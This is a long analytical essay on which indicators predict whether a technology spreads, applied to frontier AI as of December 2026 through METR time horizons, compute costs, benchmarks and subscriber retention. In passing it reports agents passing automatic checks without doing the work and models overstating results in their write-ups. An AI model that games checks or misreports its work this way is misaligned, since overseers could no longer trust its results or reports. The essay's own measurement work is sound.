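An indicator that is wrong about a third of the time could have a perfect record in these cases by luck. Lowering the upper limit on its error rate to below 10% would require 29 cases without a mistake, and lowering it to below 5% would require 59.

None of the seven indicators had a perfect record. Reach was wrong in two of seven cases, and the same method gives an upper limit of about 66% on its error rate, so the data do not rule out that it is worse than guessing. Luck could easily have produced its score. A coin would get five or more cases right 23% of the time, and with a separate coin for each of the seven indicators, at least one would do so 83% of the time. Predicting the opposite of what attention indicated would also have scored five out of seven.

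The evidence is weaker than this arithmetic suggests, because the formula assumes randomly drawn cases and rules fixed in advance. All seven cases are famous, largely because of how they ended, and whoever chose what to measure at each checkpoint knew the outcomes.

The limiting input's score depends heavily on which input a judge picks. A judge who had picked electronics for 3D television and computing power for expert systems would have got both wrong and scored two out of five. A judge who had picked public tolerance of noise instead of fuel for the supersonic airliner would have scored five out of five. People judging these technologies in 1969, 1990 and 2012 had no rule for choosing the input.

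Schmidt (2021), in *Looking ahead!*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, collected 50 indicators that might predict when a new technology is about to spread widely. Three researchers rated them on how well they predict and how much evidence supports them, and 38 were kept. The ratings are the researchers' opinions, and Schmidt did not check the indicators against technologies that had spread or failed to. The larger studies below do use historical records, though each covers only part of the list.

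### The hype cycle and the promise of recovery

The best-known theory of attention comes from Gartner, a research and consulting firm that has published a yearly "hype cycle" chart since 1995. The chart is a single curve of expectations over time. Expectations rise quickly after a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner places each year's emerging technologies along the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau.

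The curve combines two claims. The first is that excitement about a new technology tends to overshoot, which the seven cases support and few people dispute. The second is that recovery follows disappointment. This is the claim that would matter to an investor, because if it were true, a technology in the trough would be a bargain.

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the hype curve in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies in the company's reports. They suggested that forecasters look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary life-cycle models rather than assume Gartner's curve.

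Other researchers had little more success. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014), which favors the curve and offers a theoretical basis for it, conceded that research had scarcely verified it and reported only a qualitative match with publications about OLEDs (light-emitting materials used in screens). Shi and Herniman later reviewed the literature in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (2023) and concluded that academic work had done little beyond confirming that hype occurs. One study they describe, by Alkemade and Suurs, examined several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype in all three biofuel technologies. This supports the overshoot part of the curve, but a hype pattern does not show whether a technology will recover.

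Shi and Herniman also point out that the vertical axis sometimes means expectations and sometimes visibility, which researchers have measured with patents, press coverage or web searches. Different measures can peak in different years, so it is hard to say what would count as a departure from the curve. Neural networks fit badly on any measure, since they had at least two peaks and two troughs before 2012 and the curve has only one of each.

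In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts and found that only a handful of the more than 200 technologies on them had moved even roughly through the stages as predicted. The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became a routine way of writing software, and "emergent computing", which vanished from view. It also showed speech recognition as nearly ready, though the technology took decades longer to mature.

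Another of Mullany's lessons is that some major technologies went unnoticed even while they were becoming mainstream, according to *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post on the review. Studies based on these charts therefore miss some successes, which makes attention look like a better guide than it was.

The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement, disappointment and then wide adoption. Many others come into wide use without going through this cycle. It also estimated that about six in ten of the technologies that fall out of favour never recover. On those figures, a technology that has fallen out of favour has about a 40% chance of coming back, so recovery is plausible but far from assured.

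*Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020) instead used Gartner's charts to pick winners directly, ranking 151 technologies by their positions from 2008 to 2017. Augmented reality came first, followed by human augmentation, quantum computing and speech recognition, with "idea management" tenth. The rankings come entirely from Gartner's placements, so they show what Gartner considered prominent. To test attention as an indicator, somebody would have to compare the rankings with how widely people used the technologies afterwards.

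### Why bubbles form around good technologies and bad ones

Investors risk their own money, so investment ought to be a more serious signal than press coverage. *Bubbles and Crashes* is the fullest study of when investment goes wrong. Goldfarb and Kirsch took 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 from the academic literature on long waves of economic growth, and used old newspapers and financial records to find out which had set off speculation. Once their theory was final, they tested it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, keyhole surgery and liquid crystal displays. A list of seven famous examples can't provide that kind of test.

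They call a large rise and fall in share prices a boom and bust, and reserve the word "bubble" for those that also involved an influx of inexperienced investors and a popular story about the technology. Four conditions make a bubble more likely, though none guarantees one:

- Nobody knows how businesses will make money from the technology.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it.
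- A simple story, often spread by a dramatic event, aligns investors' beliefs.
- Many of the investors are novices.

None of these conditions concerns whether the technology works or whether people will want it. The uncertainty condition, for example, is about who will profit. People could see in the early 1920s that radio was useful, but nobody knew whether the money lay in broadcasting, in radio sets or in the equipment that made them, so each possibility attracted its own investors. The telephone was no less important, but after the US Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents, it was clear which company would benefit, and investors had fewer rival stories to bet on.

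Storytelling also matters to whether a technology has a boom and bust. Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic preceded a wave of 127 share offerings by aviation companies. Polyester and the laser both became important without such an event, and Goldfarb and Kirsch found no boom and bust around either.

Their clearest example compares the same technology in two cities. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric arc lamps. The demonstration was a sensation, but no bubble followed there. Brush's backers were wealthy local businessmen who mostly meant to keep their shares, and there was hardly any market for selling them. About forty dubious companies tried to raise money in the city, apparently without much success.

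In London, the Anglo-American Brush company set out to sell the same lamps, and many people invested. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. That May, the Brush company's shares lost £600,000 in value over three days. The London Stock Exchange would list small companies that the New York exchange rejected, and it settled trades every two weeks, so people could buy shares before they had the money to pay for them. The lamps were the same in both cities, so the technology cannot explain the difference between them.

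The bust also set back electric lighting in Britain. Parliament, under pressure from the gas companies, restricted it, and London had little electric lighting well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York were lit. A forecaster who judged electric light by its British record in 1885 might have concluded that the technology was weak, when the setback was financial and political.

The same four conditions can also occur with a technology that achieves little, and they do not distinguish expert systems from the internet. Symbolics made almost nothing but Lisp machines, so it was a pure play on the AI of the 1980s. Expert systems also had a simple story and no settled way to make money.

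Goldfarb and Kirsch chose innovations that economic historians already regarded as major, which excludes most technologies that failed. Their findings show that important technologies can arrive with or without a bubble, but not how often failed technologies had one. The same limit applies to a 2018 study that found bubbles around 37 of 51 innovations since 1825. The Economist cited that study, and Pearls and Irritations' *What will happen if/when the AI bubble bursts* repeats the finding.

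### What a bust reveals about a technology

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarises William Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 of them had a boom that needed a physical buildout, such as factories, tracks or power stations. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

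The two named examples are British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Investors lost money on both, but the bicycle became one of the most widely used machines in the world, while nuclear power stalled.

Because busts are so common, they carry little information about the technology. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a technology is a dead end, given that its boom has gone bust, is

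P(dead end | bust) = P(bust | dead end) × P(dead end) / P(bust).

Gildea puts the probability of a bust at 0.75. Because P(bust | dead end) cannot exceed 1, a bust can multiply the chance of a dead end by at most 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Someone who gave a technology a 30% chance of being a dead end could raise that to 40% after a bust, but only if every boom around a dead end went bust. If successes and dead ends go bust equally often, the estimate should stay at 30%. This calculation treats the technology as typical of Gildea's group, and specific evidence about its use should get more weight.

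American railways outlasted a financial bust. Companies borrowed heavily to build lines, and when they issued more bonds than investors wanted, many went bankrupt. The failures brought down one of the largest banks in New York and led to the panic of 1873, according to EconoFact. The trains kept running, and the network kept growing for another forty years.

A more recent example is the fibre-optic cable that Global Crossing, Level 3 and Qwest laid in the late 1990s for internet traffic that did not arrive in time. Fortune (2025) reports that 85–95% of that fibre was still unused four years after the bubble burst. Shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002. The traffic forecasts were wrong by years, but people kept using the internet. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe a similar contrast in the wider crash. The Nasdaq index, where most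 technology shares were listed, fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, a loss of $4.4 trillion. eToys, an online toy shop that investors had valued at $7.7 billion when its yearly revenue was $30 million, closed in 2001, but online shopping survived the crash.

In all of these cases, the crash reflected how much investors had overpaid or how early they had built. Anyone could see separately, at the time, whether people kept using the product. Internet use rose during the dot-com crash, while 3D broadcasts had tiny audiences when sales of 3D sets peaked.

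### How long replacement takes

A technology that people keep using may still take a very long time to replace an older one. Adner and Kapoor studied this problem using ten technologies introduced over forty years for lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns on chips. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that they chose a single industry to rule out the many other differences between, say, printers and televisions. They spent almost two years on fieldwork and interviewed about thirty industry experts.

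Every new technology in the study performed better than the one it was meant to replace, in one case three or four times better, yet some never reached the mainstream. The industry's official roadmaps expected new technologies to arrive in three to five years, but more often than not they took twice as long, and many never took off. The size of the performance advantage explained only a very small part of the difference in outcomes.

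Most of it came from the surroundings. Kapoor compares the situation to an excellent new camera for which nobody yet makes good enough film. The old technology has surroundings too, and these can go on improving. Kapoor and Adner, in their article *Right Tech, Wrong Time*, combined the two considerations:

| | The old technology has little room to improve | The old technology has plenty of room to improve |
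|---|---|---|
| The new technology's surroundings are ready | Fast replacement | Long coexistence |
| The new technology's surroundings are not ready | Delay, then fast replacement | Slowest replacement |

The supersonic airliner belongs in the bottom right corner because a ban kept it off overland routes while the 747 made ordinary jets cheaper to run. Electric cars in 1996 belong there too, because there were few places to charge them and petrol engines were still improving. But these placements benefit from hindsight, and the warning about seven cases applies almost equally to a sample of ten lithography technologies.

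The study still weakens the case for using the parity gap as an indicator. If all ten had already beaten their predecessors on performance, closing the gap cannot separate those that spread from those that did not. A forecaster would need to compare the whole system a customer must buy, including the charger or the film, with the whole system the customer already has, and allow for improvement in both.

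Even successful technologies look unimpressive for a long time. Bento and Wilson (2014), in *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, studied the "formative phase", the period between an invention and the point where manufacturers start building it at larger scale. In this phase, many small versions compete, and the design, market and regulations are uncertain. For the energy technologies they studied, it lasted at least a decade even on the more optimistic estimates. It was shorter for less disruptive inventions and where governments encouraged supply and demand together. They also cite earlier research on 30 products introduced in the United States, which took about 30 years on average to go from invention to sale and another 14 before sales took off.

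These 30 products all took off eventually, so the average doesn't show how long to wait before giving up on one that hasn't. It does show that a decade of disappointment is ordinary. The definition of a delayed success includes ten quiet years, and on this evidence many technologies that nobody thinks of as delayed would meet that requirement.

Bento and Wilson tried several markers for the end of the formative phase and preferred the point where a technology reaches 2.5% of its market potential. This marker is useful for studying past technologies but risky for forecasting, because the potential is known only after the market has filled up. Manufacturers had shipped about 68 million 3D televisions by the end of 2012, nearly one for every twenty homes in the world with a television. A forecaster who took those homes as the potential market would have put 3D television well past the 2.5% mark,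 a few months before broadcasters began to close their 3D channels.

Researchers can also use patents to estimate how fast a technology improves, even if it has no published price record. In 2021 Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee sorted nearly all American patents granted since 1976 into 1,757 technologies. They measured how central each technology's patents were in the citation network, meaning how often they lay on the paths connecting earlier inventions to later ones. Earlier work on about 30 technologies with directly measured progress had found that those with more central patents improved faster, and Singh and colleagues used this relationship to estimate rates for the others. The estimates ranged from about 2% a year for mechanical skin treatments such as hair removal to more than 200% a year for some kinds of networked software. More than four-fifths of the technologies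 had estimated rates below 25% a year.

Estimating improvement rates from citations could fill the largest gap in the table, where five of the seven technologies had no usable record of improvement at their checkpoints, but it has not done so yet. The relationship between citations and improvement is based on 30 technologies, and a fair test would have to estimate each rate using only the citations that existed at the checkpoint. The rate also doesn't measure demand. Aircraft were getting faster until 1969, so an accurate forecast of their speed would have made the case for Concorde look stronger.

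### Which indicators survive

Steady improvement holds up as an indicator only for forecasting cost or performance. Farmer and Lafond's back-test on 53 technologies supports this use, although they had removed the technologies that were not improving. Steady improvement does not indicate whether customers want the technology, and in the one case where this indicator was favourable, customers did not want it.

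The limiting-input indicator is still useful in a broader form. The lithography study suggests asking what else has to exist before a customer can benefit, and whether it is on its way. For electric cars, that question would have directed attention to charging stations as well as batteries. Much of the original indicator's good score comes from knowing afterwards which input mattered. The parity gap is still useful for estimating dates, provided that the forecaster compares whole systems and allows for improvement in the older one.

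Hindsight makes the paid niche and reach look like better indicators than they are. Accounts of solar power usually mention its early use on satellites, while hardly anyone remembers the several thousand expert systems that American companies were using in 1990, because nothing came of them. Reach is harder to dismiss because it was correct in five of seven cases, but nobody has tested it against eventual success or failure in a large sample. The closest test is Yousef and colleagues' study of patent combinations, where nearly all the accuracy came from the calendar year.

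Attention, whether in the form of press coverage, Gartner's charts or rising share prices, does not predict whether a technology will succeed. It depends on how easy the technology is to explain and invest in, and successes and failures have both received it. A collapse in attention or investment is an equally poor guide, so a bust is not enough evidence to call a technology a dead end.

Of the indicators that nobody has tested properly, repeat use is the most promising. It was right in three of the four cases where it could be measured, and in the fourth the result depended on what counts as a stall. A proper test would need records of use, not sales, for several dozen technologies, including abandoned ones. The records that matter most are the hardest to get, because companies rarely publish usage figures for products that few people still use.

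## Frontier AI measured by the technical indicators

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available, which in late 2026 come mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Four of the seven indicators concern the technology rather than its buyers: steady improvement, the limiting input, the parity gap and reach. The checkpoint is December 2026, and nobody yet knows the outcome.

### How a time horizon is calculated

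The most widely followed measure of improvement is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents, which are models equipped with tools for acting on a computer, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

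METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

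probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

The models' success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. In spring 2026 METR put the best public models' 50% horizon at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. These horizons imply a curve with a slope (β) of about 0.67, on which the models would complete 31% of tasks that take a person 40 hours but reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take about 45 seconds. The 45-second figure only illustrates the shape of the curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

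A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The record since 2019

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, lists the leading horizon for each year.

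| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The three full yearly increases were eightfold, tenfold and ninefold, about as regular as the rise in airliner speeds before 1960. A ninefold increase each year means a doubling every 3.8 months. METR's 2025 paper found a slower average doubling time of seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024.

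By January 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the original tasks had taken its contractors eight hours or less, so it added longer ones and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. METR acknowledged in its *Progress Report* (2026) that this version was nearly saturated within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. In May METR began warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

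The organisation then built longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The 27-hour figure can't be reliably compared with the table's 12 hours for February, because the two estimates come from different tasks and the earlier one was very uncertain. Comparing them would suggest a doubling every 7.7 months, about half the reported pace.

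The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the ratio between two models' horizons would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with several treatments of the human data. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the reanalysis did not test.

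*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a separate set of machine-learning problems. It estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, fairly close to METR's, but gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's figure.

METR has acknowledged the other weaknesses. The people it times are new to each task, so an employee who knows the project would need less time. Its tasks are cleaner than real work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR (2026) estimated in March that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double the 80% horizons. According to Metavert, reviewers threw out at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because agents had found ways to pass the check without doing the work.

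METR saw no sign of a slowdown, and an exponential curve fitted its 2019–2025 data better than the alternatives it tried. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so nobody can tell from these data where growth will stop, just as nobody could tell from the speed record in 1969.

### Cheaper computation and larger budgets

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI was short of computing power, and developers have since bought far more of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 21 trillion trillion operations. That is roughly 45 million times as many as training AlexNet took in 2012, which works out to a doubling about every five months.

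Part of this growth came from cheaper computation and part from larger budgets, and only the first counts as a favourable trend in the limiting input. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In the same year Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs, counting hardware and energy, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Taking 4.5 as the growth in computation,

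4.5 ≈ 2.4 (more money) × 1.9 (more computation per dollar).

Measured in doublings, larger budgets accounted for about 58% of the growth and cheaper computation for the other 42%. The split is rough because the periods do not match exactly, but it still differs markedly from the years between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, when faster hardware and better software accounted for nearly all the growth.

Training budgets cannot grow 2.4-fold a year for long. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's training run at about $40 million, and at that growth rate a run in 2033 would cost around $250 billion. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving at their current pace, training computation would double every 13 months instead of every five or six.

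Developers would still benefit from better training methods. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. But researchers find such methods partly by running experiments, which also need computation.

Whether a shortage of computation will therefore slow AI research is a live dispute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI assistance has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into such a shortage, which rules out the strongest versions of the argument that economists have made. Davidson still thinks that the shortage could begin to bite later, and always considered that version more plausible. Outsiders have little to judge by. METR reported no foreseeable bottlenecks after examining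 Anthropic's research, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks removed from the public version. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

### What it costs to keep AI useful

Cheaper computers did little for expert systems such as XCON, because keeping the rules up to date cost as much as ever. A company that uses a language model does not write rules for every new product. The developer trains a new model and spreads the cost over all its customers, as the makers of tax software do. Cottier and colleagues also found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. They cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

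Total spending has risen anyway, because people give the models more to do. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026), and the heaviest users reached $23,000 (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per day, so eight hours of agent work cost very roughly $420.

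Frontier AI's closest equivalent to XCON's upkeep is the human time spent checking what agents produce. METR's *Notes* report that, in one test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. Researchers interviewed at OpenAI complained of "AI slop". Nobody has published how many minutes of checking an accepted piece of work requires, or whether that number is falling. If it is not falling, cheaper computation would help frontier AI only as much as it helped expert systems.

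### Mathematics and other work that a computer can check

Frontier models have mostly closed the gap with skilled people on tasks where a program can verify the answer. Kinniment and colleagues found that the models usually matched or beat the professionals METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

Frontier AI has improved fastest in mathematics. When Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problem set, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared it saturated. Like METR's older tasks, it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

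On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end, so the proof is evidence of what a specialist and a model can do together.

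Mathematics suits current methods for two reasons. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a computer can recognise success, as it often can in mathematics. A mathematician also needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail first, whereas a program that must run every night has to work nearly every time.

Proofs written in ordinary prose are still laborious to check. On 6 October OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

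Frontier AI also applies to many kinds of work. A single model writes software, searches for security flaws and proves theorems without the separate set of rules that the builders of XCON and its sales program had to write for each. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer, using less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends in these domains but very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

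### Research without an answer key

Models do much worse when success depends on judgement. In its November tests, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff did see some progress in evaluation design, rating newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

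Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention directly for Epoch AI. Two models had to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently found, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

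Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a newsletter post on the same two cases, argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they test only work whose answers are easy to verify. Two papers and one new method are a tiny sample, and an author grading a rival attempt at the same question may be a harsh judge. But the agents failed at the same stage both times, after the engineering was done.

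Evidence from inside AI companies is more favourable. Anthropic's benchmark scores on well-defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

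AI agents that only do the engineering can make a laboratory much faster if good ideas are plentiful and testing them is slow. OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

Airlines did not pay for speed, so the trend in aircraft speed was a poor guide to the market for Concorde. Time horizons would mislead in the same way if users needed something that this metric does not measure.

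Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based estimates are misleading, and that the gap between them and results in actual work is growing. Naam compared these estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google on work that employees had given to agents. For the same models, the benchmark-based 80% horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam puts the internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

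The success rates OpenAI published in November are a way to check this. They cover research tasks that staff delegated to agents and the agents finished without anyone stepping in.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve can be fitted to each column by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. The 50% horizon is then about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. So the horizon for real work grew somewhat more slowly than the one for METR's tasks, and in October it was about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR reported. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. Those two figures lie far outside the data, and each curve rests on only two points, but they are consistent with Naam's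 point that agents got much better at long tasks and hardly more dependable on short ones.

Other explanations could account for part of the gap. An employee who knows the project may need two hours for work that would take one of METR's contractors a day. Some delegated tasks may be impossible, and if one in ten were, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to score 80% overall. OpenAI also noted that its mix of tasks had changed, so people may have learned which tasks to delegate.

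The gap affects how to read the companies' announcements. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the October curve, agents would complete about one in six tasks of three working days, so they can do such work, but not reliably.

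Models with better benchmark scores seem to help their users more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. But the task had a clear numerical goal, and benchmarks should be most informative for tasks like that.

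### The readings for December 2026

| Indicator | Work that a computer can check | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Favourable | Missing |
| Limiting input | Favourable | Missing |
| Parity gap | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Reach | Favourable | Unfavourable |

Rating steady improvement as favourable is slightly generous, because the definition requires a decade and METR's record starts in 2019. Open-ended work has no comparable record, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends there to remain hard to establish. Computation, the limiting input for checkable work, is getting cheaper. The limiting input for open-ended work is people who can tell a good result from a plausible one, and no one has measured whether models are reducing the need for them.

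## Frontier AI measured by use, revenue and investment

The three remaining indicators (repeat use, paid niche and attention) concern the people who use, pay for and invest in frontier AI. Buyers can mislead forecasters as badly as speed records did. Airlines took and then dropped options on supersonic airliners, and families bought 3D televisions but watched them in 2D. The useful evidence is therefore what people did after their first purchase or visit.

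### Head counts and habits

OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google says its Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users. Someone who sends a single message counts towards either total, and a service that loses half its users every year can still grow if it gains more than it loses.

The most detailed evidence on habits is a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published in September 2025. By that July, about 700 million people a week were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 25 messages per person per week. A year earlier, between 150 and 200 million weekly users sent about 451 million messages a day, or 16 to 21 per person per week. Use per person therefore rose by between a fifth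 and three-fifths while the number of users more than tripled. Later users are usually less keen than early ones, so a rising average is a good sign.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups of people who joined at the same time became more active as the models improved and users found new uses, whereas the audience for 3D Olympic highlights shrank within days. But OpenAI has an interest in the result, and it reported each group's activity but not the share of members who had left.

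The number of work-related messages more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025. Their share of all messages fell from 47% to 27%, a drop Gizmodo highlighted, but the total grew almost sixfold.

### Subscribers who leave

Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and three colleagues analysed credit and debit card records covering 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one major AI service, according to Lisa (2026), *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*. The table shows how many subscribers each company kept for a year, according to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

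| Service | Still paying after a year |
|---|---|
| Netflix and Spotify | nearly 70% |
| OpenAI | about 45% |
| xAI | about 33% |
| Anthropic | about 30% |
| Google | 25% |

Lisa gives the lowest figure as 20%, but on either account the AI companies keep far fewer customers than the streaming services do.

The monthly pattern is less discouraging, because losses slowed sharply after the first month. OpenAI kept 77% of new subscribers after one month and 45% after a year, so after the first month it lost an average of about 5% of the remaining subscribers each month. Many people seem to pay for a month to try the service, and most of those who stay longer are still subscribed after a year.

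Some of those who left were still using AI. Egan and colleagues found that subscribers were much less loyal to any one company than to AI itself. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to it or renewed rose by about 25% that month. Someone who cancels ChatGPT and subscribes to Claude counts as a loss for OpenAI but still pays for AI, so the study gives a lower limit on how many people keep paying. Nobody has published the figure for all the services combined.

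Most ChatGPT users don't pay. ChatGPT has passed 100 million paid plans, or about eight for every 100 weekly users. Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*, warns against comparing this with the 50 million that OpenAI announced in February, which left out business plans. Heavy free use shows that people come back, but not what they would pay. OpenAI is now trying to earn money from free users through advertising.

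### AI inside office software

The sale of an office suite with an AI assistant doesn't show whether staff will use the assistant. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it had sold 15 million paid seats of its Copilot assistant, compared with about 450 million business seats for the whole suite.

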